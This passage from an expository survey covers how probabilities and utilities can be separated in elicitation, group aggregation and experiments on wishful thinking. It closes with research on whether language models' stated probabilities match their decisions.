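This is half of hers for every a, so he also reports 0.75. More data will not reveal the difference between them. If a further test gives a result that is four times as probable with contaminated grain as with clean grain, both inspectors will raise their estimates to 12/13, or about 0.92.

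A rational procedure therefore fixes only the product of prior and loss. Rubin did not think this made anyone less Bayesian, and he noted that people can still state a prior and a loss separately or adopt extra axioms that separate them. The first inspector can still report her probability of 1/2, but a reader cannot work it out from her estimates alone or use them to check it.

### Paying for honest forecasts

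One way to encourage people to report their probabilities honestly is to pay them by a scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, a forecaster who reports r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event occurs and r² if it does not. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is:

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

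The last term does not depend on the report, so the best choice is r = p. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

The calculation assumes that the penalty hurts equally whether or not the event occurs. Suppose money is worth k times as much to the forecaster if it occurs. The forecaster will then minimise:

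k × p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

The best report is:

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and k = 2, this is 2/3. Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much if his wife died, so he would tell us that she had a two-in-three chance of living, the same probability we would infer from his bets.

Another method finds the known probability q at which the forecaster is indifferent between a lottery that pays a prize with probability q and a bet that pays the same prize if the event occurs. The bet is worth k × p to Mr Smith, and the lottery is worth q × (kp + 1 − p), because he might win the lottery whether or not the event occurs. He is indifferent when q is kp / (kp + 1 − p), the same wrong answer.

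### Forecasters with something at stake

De Finetti hoped that small payments would keep the uneven value of money from distorting the answers. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, proved that this works only if the expert's other wealth is independent of the event. The farmer who gave a failed harvest a probability of 0.2, but would value money four times as much if the harvest failed, would report 0.5 even if we paid him in pennies.

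Kadane and Winkler published a fuller analysis in 1988, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted it as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. The analysis also covers promissory notes, where the expert names a fair price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event occurs.

| | Lottery | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar adds the same utility | accurate | accurate |
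| The value of a dollar varies with wealth, but the expert has no stake in the event | accurate | accurate only in the limit, as payments approach zero |
| The value of a dollar varies with wealth, and the expert has a stake in the event | can be wrong | can be wrong |

In the first row, even an expert who stands to gain a fortune from the event will report honestly, because the fortune does not change how much the payment is worth to the expert.

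Kadane and Winkler found especially extreme results in a market at equilibrium. Suppose an investor thinks an event is 80% likely and can buy contracts for 60 cents that pay a dollar if it occurs. Each purchase makes him richer if the event occurs and poorer if it does not, so a further contract is worth less to him. He stops buying when the next one is worth 60 cents to him. If we then offer him a small payment under a scoring rule, his best report is 0.6, so we learn only the market price, which we already knew, and nothing about his opinion.

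The simplest remedy is to ask experts who have no stake in the event, but people who know a subject well often have money or a reputation invested in it. If we know k, we can reverse the formula and recover p, but finding k is the original problem again. Tsakas describes two mechanisms from 1999 meant to avoid this problem. One, by Edi Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray, first measures the expert's hidden gains and losses, which works only if the outside interest is financial. The other, which Karni also proposed separately, assumes that utility has limits and uses larger and larger payments, which are either extremely expensive or hypothetical.

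Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, settles for less. He adds one question, which reveals whether a report is too high or too low but not by how much. Suppose a Democrat has reported a probability that her party's candidate will win an election. Her reward was a chance of a fixed prize, which removes any distortion from her attitude to risk. The researcher then offers to toss a coin in one of two ways:

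- Heads brings her the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings her only the prize, and tails brings only the donation.

Suppose she gives the candidate a 0.5 chance of winning, the donation would raise this to 0.6, and the prize is worth 2 to her if he wins and 1 if he loses. The prize is then worth 1.5 without the donation and 1.6 with it, so she prefers to have them together. The donation has a 0.5 chance under either option, so her wish to help the candidate cannot explain her choice. If she chooses the first option, money is worth more to her if he wins, which is exactly when her report is too high. If she chooses the second, her report is too low, and if she is indifferent, it is accurate.

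The test assumes that she thinks the donation would help, and that the donation would not change how much she values the prize once the result is known. Like Drèze's method with the sailor, the test uses an action that changes the odds, but here the researcher takes the action. Tsakas's proxy method recovers the probability itself, but needs more answers.

If this test showed that Democrats and Republicans were both reporting their beliefs accurately, any gap between their forecasts would be a real disagreement about who would win. If it showed that each group overstated its own candidate's chances, at least part of the gap would come from what they want.

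## Can a group combine its beliefs and its values separately?

Alice and Bob run a café and must decide together whether to sign a long lease. A theatre may open next door, which would make the street much busier. Alice wants crowds and thinks the theatre will probably open, while Bob wants a quiet street and thinks it probably won't. Not signing is worth 0 to both of them.

| | Probability that the theatre opens | Utility of the lease if it opens | Utility of the lease if it doesn't | Expected utility of the lease |
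|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both want to sign. But if they average their probabilities and their utilities separately, the lease has an expected utility of −0.5 and they should turn it down.

Looking at one state at a time shows what goes wrong. The state in which the theatre opens contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to Alice's expected utility and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 to Bob's, an average of 0.35. The average probability times the average utility is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The other state has the same gap. In each state, the partner who thinks the state likely is also the one who likes the lease in that state, and averaging probabilities and utilities separately ignores this connection.

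Suppose there are two more partners. Olga has Alice's beliefs and Bob's values, and Tom has Bob's beliefs and Alice's values. Olga and Tom each expect the lease to be worth −1.7. The four partners' expected utilities average −0.5. Averaging their beliefs and values separately gives the same result, because beliefs and values are now unrelated across the group.

A person's preference therefore depends on how their beliefs and values combine, and averaging the two separately across people may not preserve that combination. Alice and Bob each have a definite probability and a definite utility throughout, so the example doesn't show that one person's beliefs and values are inseparable.

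### Why no other rule works

A more complicated rule than averaging does not solve the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered every rule that meets these conditions:

- The group maximises expected utility.
- Its probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
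- If all the members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another one that is available.

They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member, whatever the others think. Economists call such a rule dictatorial.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a slightly stronger version of the last condition, known as a Pareto principle: if every member likes one option at least as much as another, so does the group. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that when everyone agrees on the odds, a condition of this kind makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, applies the same mathematics to people who disagree about the odds. Apart from a constant, the group's expected utility for any act f must be:

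EU(f) = a × EU_Alice(f) + b × EU_Bob(f)

The weights a and b cannot be negative, and they cannot both be 0 unless the group is indifferent to everything.

Now consider a parking space that is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob. If the group gets it only when an event E occurs, the formula gives:

p(E) × u(parking space) = a × p_Alice(E)

If E is certain, both probabilities are 1, so u(parking space) = a. If a is above 0, we can divide by it, and the group's probability for every event must equal Alice's. If b is above 0, the group must also have Bob's probabilities, by the same argument applied to something only Bob wants. Alice's and Bob's probabilities differ, so one of the weights must be 0. If Bob's weight is 0, the group ranks everything as Alice does.

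The requirement that beliefs and values be combined separately extends this to every other case. The group's utilities are now Alice's, and they cannot change when only beliefs change, so they remain hers even if her beliefs about the theatre move closer to Bob's or further from them. The group's probabilities cannot change when only values change, so they also remain hers, even if she and Bob come to want the same things.

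The argument about the parking space did not assume that the group combines its beliefs and values separately. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that two people who differ in both beliefs and values generally have no compromise that maximises expected utility and respects their shared preferences. They found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that a compromise still requires very restrictive conditions when utility can vary with the state. Respecting every unanimous preference therefore generally conflicts with giving the group a single probability and utility, however it arrives at them.

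Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) extended the result to larger groups and to Savage's theory. If the group must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and nobody objects, every member needs a positive weight, which rules out even a dictatorship. His proofs require enough variety among the members. The theorem does not apply to the four café partners because Alice shares her values with Tom, and Bob shares his with Olga, so nothing could matter to only one of them.

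### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most theorists who discuss the conflict would give up the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that the principle is too broad in any case. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity*. He argues that an outsider deciding whether to fund the bridge needs reasons, and these people's reasons conflict, so their agreement gives the outsider no reason either to fund the bridge or to refuse.

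*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing (which is fatal) and 0 to not fighting, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so they cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, though they do not argue that society should forbid it.

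They therefore propose a weaker condition. If every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be too, but only if the members agree on the probability of each possible result of those options. They proved that a group maximising expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. Separate averaging is therefore possible, though some weights may be negative unless we add further conditions.

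The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, but it is surprising that a condition about *agreed* probabilities can settle how to combine the others. Suppose the council may close the café's car park, and Alice gives this a probability of 0.3 and Bob 0.7. They roll a fair die. Let E be the event that the die shows 1 or 2 and the theatre opens, or the die shows 3 to 6 and the car park closes. Their probabilities for E are:

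- Alice: 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5
- Bob: 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.5

Alice and Bob are both indifferent between betting on E and betting against it, so the group must be too, and must give E a probability of 0.5. If the group's probability for the theatre is 0.7, its probability for the car park closing must then be 0.4. Both numbers are three quarters of the way from Bob's probability to Alice's. Many such events together force the group to use the same weights for every event.

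Averaging also holds approximately when a group departs slightly from unanimity. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows a group to prefer one option to another when no member does, provided the group's utilities for the two never differ by more than some small amount ε. The group's utility then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

### Should the group overrule its members?

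If a group gives up the general Pareto principle, it may reject what all its members want. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, points out that the members might insist on their choice even when they know they disagree about all the beliefs and values behind it. He also doubts that the duel is a good model for an expert panel. In a panel Raiffa described in 1968, averaging the experts' probabilities and utilities reverses their unanimous advice. Society can form its own view of duelling, whereas Raiffa's decision maker has only the experts' opinions to go on.

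Alice and Bob can reasonably sign the lease if no one else will bear the consequences, since each expects to gain. But someone deciding on their behalf cannot expect the lease to benefit both, because it is good for Alice only if the theatre's chance of opening is above 2/3, and good for Bob only if it is below 1/3. Whether or not the theatre opens, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2. If we can compare their utilities at all, this is a strong reason to discount their agreement.

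The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test that reflects this difference. A group should respect a shared preference only if each member would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. The lease fails this test, because Alice would value it at −1.7 if she shared Bob's opinion of the theatre. Metschl notes that sometimes no shared preference passes it.

Replacing exact probabilities with ranges helps in some cases. Suppose people prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in their range. If Alice's range is 0.5 to 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1 to 0.6, a group can respect both by using only probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. But Nakamura (2025) proved in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that this solution can fail when people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. If no probability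 is among the most plausible for everyone, the group must ignore someone, even if the members' opinions are almost identical.

Sharing a range of probabilities doesn't prevent spurious unanimity either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Each can find a probability in that range that favours a reform, but they rely on different ones. If Alice and Bob shared this range, she could defend the lease with 0.8 and he with 0.2.

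### Agreement based on different information

Gilboa and colleagues' condition still counts some agreements that it arguably should not. Mongin gives an example with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose that 1% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We then ask each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two.

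Suppose both people say 1%. Someone who drew a white ball will give this answer, because the number is then even only if the other person drew a white ball too. Someone who drew a black ball would say 99%. We can therefore infer that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even, although both people think this very unlikely. Gilboa and colleagues' condition would make the group's probability 1%, because the members agree on it. If the two people hear each other's answers, they will both work out that the number is even, and the problem disappears.

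*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this kind of objection under the name "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Pivato. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a political example. Everyone in a group wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe that leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said so and were right. Others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The members agree about the economy for conflicting reasons, so Dietrich requires a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probability of *every* event.

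### What happens when the group learns something?

Dietrich also asks how a group should change its mind. In his version of the duel, the first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
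| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both men now learn that the second has no better weapon. If we average their probabilities and then update, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. If each man updates first and we then average, it is (0.94 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.72. In this version the second man does not mind dying, and the average utilities are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The duel is therefore worth 0.08 if the group averages before updating and −0.19 if it averages afterwards, so its decision depends on the order.

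The methods give different results because the news rules out only 10% of the first man's probability but 70% of the second man's. When each man rescales what is left to add up to 1, the second man's numbers more than triple, while the first man's rise by only about 11%. The second man's view of who is stronger therefore has more influence on the new average than on the old one.

Geometric averaging avoids this. For two members with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In general, with weights w that are not negative and add up to 1:

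p(s) is proportional to p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ

The first man thinks it 17 times as likely that he is stronger as that his opponent is, and the second man thinks the two equally likely. The group's ratio is √(17 × 1), or about 4.1. The news about the weapon doesn't change either man's ratio or the group's, so the group gives the first man a 0.80 chance of winning whether we average the men's ratios before or after the news.

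Dietrich proved that combining values linearly, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and beliefs geometrically is the only way for a group to meet three conditions. The group must update its preferences by Bayes' rule, respect unanimity when all members' beliefs coincide, and never change its preferences abruptly in response to tiny changes in its members' preferences. The result assumes that there are three or more states and that the members agree at least one is possible. Dietrich conjectures that a group that updates by Bayes' rule and also meets Gilboa and colleagues' stronger condition would have to take all its beliefs from one member.

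Geometric averaging gives the right answer in the urn example if the states record what each person drew. Each person has ruled out every state in which their own ball was black. A state that either person has ruled out gets a group probability of 0, so only the state with two white balls remains. But the group also gives a state a probability of 0 if any member with a positive weight does so by mistake.

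Geometric averages also depend on how finely we divide the states. With equal weights, Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 give the theatre a probability of 0.5. Suppose we divide "no theatre" into "a bank opens instead" (Alice 0.05, Bob 0.89) and "the site stays empty" (Alice 0.05, Bob 0.01). The group's probability for the theatre rises to 0.56, although neither partner has changed their mind about it. A linear average would stay at 0.5. Dietrich replies that in practice people often revise their old probabilities when they become aware of new possibilities, so a linear average might change too.

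## Do the stakes change what deciders believe?

Alice's probability for the theatre was 0.9, regardless of what the lease was worth to her. According to the invariance claim, changing the prizes should not change anyone's probabilities. Yet optimists seem to expect the outcomes they want, and pessimists seem to expect the ones they fear. We might hope to detect this by offering people bets on the same event at different stakes and observing their choices.

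Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen proved in *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (2016) that this test can fail. They imagine a man betting on whether it will rain more in northern or southern Ghana tomorrow. When both results pay $100, he gives the north a 0.5 probability of getting more rain. He lowers that probability to 0.4 when the prize for the north rises to $1,000, and to 0.2 when it rises to $10,000, because he thinks luck is against him. His choices may still satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

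### A pessimist who bets like everyone else

Suppose Rosa and Sam consider bets on this rain that pay $100 if the south gets more. Rosa's probability that the north gets more is 0.5 whatever the stakes, and her utility for $x is √x. Sam values every dollar equally, but his probability that the north gets more falls as the prize for that outcome rises.

| Prize if the north gets more rain | Rosa's probability for the north | Sam's probability for the north | Sure sum that each finds as good as the bet |
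|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100 |
| $400 | 0.5 | 0.417 | $225 |
| $900 | 0.5 | 0.375 | $400 |
| $10,000 | 0.5 | 0.295 | $3,025 |

With a $400 prize, Rosa's expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which is the utility of $225. Sam's is 0.417 × 400 + 0.583 × 100, or about 225. We can find a suitable probability for Sam whatever the two prizes are, so he and Rosa can rank all bets on the rain in the same order.

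To see why, take anyone with a fixed probability p and a utility u, and let EU be the value of a bet that pays x₁ in one state and x₂ in the other. If f is a rising function, ranking bets by f(EU) leads to the same choices. A bet that pays x in both states is then worth f(u(x)), so f(u(x)) must be the new utility of x. The new probability q of the first state has to satisfy:

f(EU) = q × f(u(x₁)) + (1 − q) × f(u(x₂))

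This gives:

q = [f(EU) − f(u(x₂))] / [f(u(x₁)) − f(u(x₂))]

EU always lies between u(x₁) and u(x₂), so q lies between 0 and 1. In Sam's case, f squares Rosa's utilities. Any f that curves upwards like this lowers the probability of the better prize, making the decider a pessimist, while an f that flattens out makes the decider an optimist. With three or more states, each f allows several ways to distribute this change in probability among them.

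Unlike Mr Smith's double, who had one probability for all bets and a utility that varied with the state, Sam has the same utility in every state but a probability that changes with the bet.

The difference between Rosa and Sam matters to an adviser. Suppose the adviser knows that the north's chance is 0.5 and works out Sam's utility from his choices. The adviser will conclude that $x is worth √x to Sam, and tell him to take a sure $240 instead of the bet with the $400 prize. But Sam values every dollar equally, so at the true odds the bet is worth $250 to him. Dillenberger and colleagues raise this problem for medicine, where an expert may combine a patient's utilities with probabilities the patient does not know. If the patient is a pessimist, the expert will overestimate the patient's dislike of risk.

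Many other ways of adjusting beliefs to the stakes can be detected from people's choices. The maxmin rule uses different probabilities for different bets, and it violates the sure-thing principle. *Twisting the truth* (Kovach 2020) describes people who overestimate the probability of states in which something they already own pays well, so what they own can reverse their choice between two other options. Sam's adjustment can't be detected from his choices because his probabilities change by exactly the amount that his different utility requires.

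### When belief and desire both move

Baccelli generalises the result by letting the probability and the utility both vary with the act. In his example, act f pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on which of three states is true, and act g pays 2, 2 or 32. On the ordinary description, the states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and utility equals the amount paid. Act f is then as good as getting 25 for certain, and g is as good as getting 8 for certain.

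We can describe the same person differently. For f, let the utility of x be √x and let the probabilities be 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. The expected utility is 5, which is again the utility of 25. For g, let the utility of x be the logarithm of x to base 2 and let the probabilities be 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The expected utility is 3, which is the utility of 8. If we adjust every other act in the same way, all the choices stay the same.

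This can happen when influencing the odds takes effort. A manager who works harder may make high profits more likely but enjoy the rewards less. The two effects can cancel out, so that the manager satisfies Savage's postulates. Drèze used a sailor's influence over the odds to find the sailor's beliefs, but that method assumed that the crew did not change what money was worth to him in each state. Mr Smith's bets could reveal his attitude to risk because it was the same under every description. Bets cannot do this in Baccelli's example, because the shape of the utility function can differ from one act to another.

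Choices among bets therefore cannot establish that someone's beliefs don't depend on the stakes. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest adding lotteries with known odds. If Sam accepts that a coin is fair, a toss for $400 or $100 is worth $250 to him, compared with $225 for the same prizes on the rain. Rosa values both at $225. Ellsberg predicted the same kind of preference as Sam's in his two-urn example, and here it would reveal pessimism. But to draw that conclusion, we have to assume that money has the same utility for Sam whether he wins it on a coin or on the weather. Some theories of ambiguity drop that assumption and explain the same preference with two utility functions and no pessimism.

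### Asking people who have something at stake

The other approach is to ask people what they believe while varying what they stand to gain or lose. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed people a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. They also received an award that did not depend on their prediction. For some people the award rose with the later price, and for others it fell as that price rose. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low prices, and paying more for accuracy did not reduce the bias.

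Hedging cannot explain this result, because it would have shifted predictions in the opposite direction. Someone whose award is small when the price is low has a reason to predict a low price, since they would then receive the accuracy bonus when they most need it.

A later replication by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) found apparent pessimism instead. In *Wishful betting* (Lahav and Santo, 2022), people profited from either buying or selling wheat, so they had a stake in its price. They bet more on the prices they wanted, but their beliefs showed no bias. Inferring their beliefs from the size of their bets would therefore have wrongly suggested wishful thinking.

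Most laboratory studies had offered people gains, so Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested threats instead in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their first experiment, a striped pattern tilted to the left or right flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and the other meant no shock. People then said which way the pattern had tilted. Their answer did not affect the shock, and they earned more for accurate answers. The threatening direction changed between trials, so a general tendency to see patterns as tilting left could not affect the result.

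Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. In all four experiments, people were less accurate when the screen showed the threatening pattern.

| Task | Threat | People | Fall in accuracy for threatening patterns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one pattern | electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| Tilt of one pattern | losing money | 221 | 16.5 |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns | losing money | 426 | 4.3 |
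| Whether red or blue dots are in the majority | losing money | 407 | 8.5 |

On average, people identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. The gap was wider for patterns that were harder to read. People who showed more wishful thinking in one half of the trials also tended to show more in the other half.

The size of the threat mattered much less than its presence. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the money as either a loss or a gain. People again showed wishful thinking about losses, but they were pessimistic about gains.

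### A changed belief or a convenient answer?

A person with an outside interest in an event may misreport a belief that has not changed, as Mr Smith would under a scoring rule. Such misreporting is unlikely in the shock experiment. Participants also reported how confident they were, for a prize of €1 or €20, under a rule that rewarded honest answers whatever their attitude to risk. A shock lasting a twentieth of a second should hardly affect how much €20 is worth to them. Participants' reported beliefs shifted about as much as their answers did.

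The threatening pattern appeared half the time, but people on average put the probability that they had seen it at 48.6%. The difference is small but hard to explain as misperception alone. If fear had only made people misread some patterns, and they had allowed for this, their average would have been 50%.

In the experiments with losses, hedging would favour reporting the threatening pattern, because a correct answer would then bring the bonus just after a loss, when money would be worth slightly more. People did the opposite. The pessimism about gains is harder to interpret, because hedging could produce it too.

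Paying more for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make people more accurate. In the first three experiments, bonuses up to 200 times as large did not reduce it. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who worked harder and became more accurate when the bonus was larger also showed less wishful thinking. It seems the larger bonus led them to gather better evidence, not to judge the same evidence more honestly.

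These experiments count against the invariance claim as a description of people, at least when they face a threat and the evidence is unclear, but not as a standard of rationality. Misreading the pattern did not make the shock any less likely, and it cost participants money.

### Probabilities and decisions in language models

Stating a probability can influence what a person decides next, which makes it hard to compare the stated probability with the decision. Researchers can avoid this with a language model by asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in a separate one.

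Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this method on four medical tasks, without assuming how bad the models considered each possible mistake. One test checks whether the model's decisions reveal anything about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model must have used information that its stated probability did not include. A second test checks whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rises.

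They tested four models from 2025: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of completeness. The failures were largest for Llama. Adding its decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average, compared with 5% or 6% for the other three. Only one combination, Llama on children with fever, clearly failed the second test. Llama's probabilities also changed substantially when the prompt described a penalty for inaccuracy. The other models' probabilities changed little more than they did when the same question was repeated.

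Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated each answer a model gave as a noisy sign of one underlying degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They estimated the belief from some of the answers and used that estimate to predict the others.

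For the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, one stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same stakes in three ways, all implying that a model should act if the probability was above one third. They stated that threshold directly, said a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was described as a bet, but the strongest models showed almost no difference.

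A mismatch between two conversations need not mean that a model is incoherent, because the model may have reached different beliefs in each. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the models' answers came from differences in their reasoning.

### Training models to keep their beliefs fixed

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether stakes change the probability a model reports. The researchers asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence, said how bad each mistake would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without showing reasoning, this added information moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage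 points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated.

The researchers then trained each model to repeat its original probability and choose the act with the lowest expected cost. This reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points and made the decisions more consistent, including on subjects outside the training. But with new kinds of payoff, where the training had included no similar description of the costs, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training the models to write out the calculation usually worked better, but on these payoffs three of the six models then did worse than when they were simply told to reason step by step. The training used each model's own probabilities as the target, so it could make a model consistent without making it more accurate.

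### What prediction leaves open

Different beliefs can predict the same behaviour, so predicting a model's decisions well does not tell us what it believes. Suppose a model recommends a test whenever its estimated belief in kidney disease is above 0.2. We can say that it considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. We can also multiply the odds of disease by four in every case, so that 0.2 becomes 0.5, and say that it considers the two mistakes equally bad. Both descriptions imply the same decisions. Smolin and Wilder choose between them by assuming that the model's stated probabilities equal its beliefs on average. If a model exaggerated every stated probability in a regular way, their method would raise its estimated beliefs and thresholds together, and could still predict its decisions well.

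Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, met the same difficulty in a statistical model of choice. Simulated choices showed how closely a decider followed expected utility but barely separated its beliefs from its utilities. Adding choices with known odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but with a realistic amount of data it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes every such test of coherence acts on some probability and some utility, but both could be terrible.

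Sam would pass the tests that compare a probability from one conversation with decisions from another. If we asked him about the rain without mentioning prizes, he would say 0.5, and his bets would fit that number because they are the same as Rosa's. We could detect his pessimism only if we asked for his probability again after he had seen the prizes and he answered honestly.
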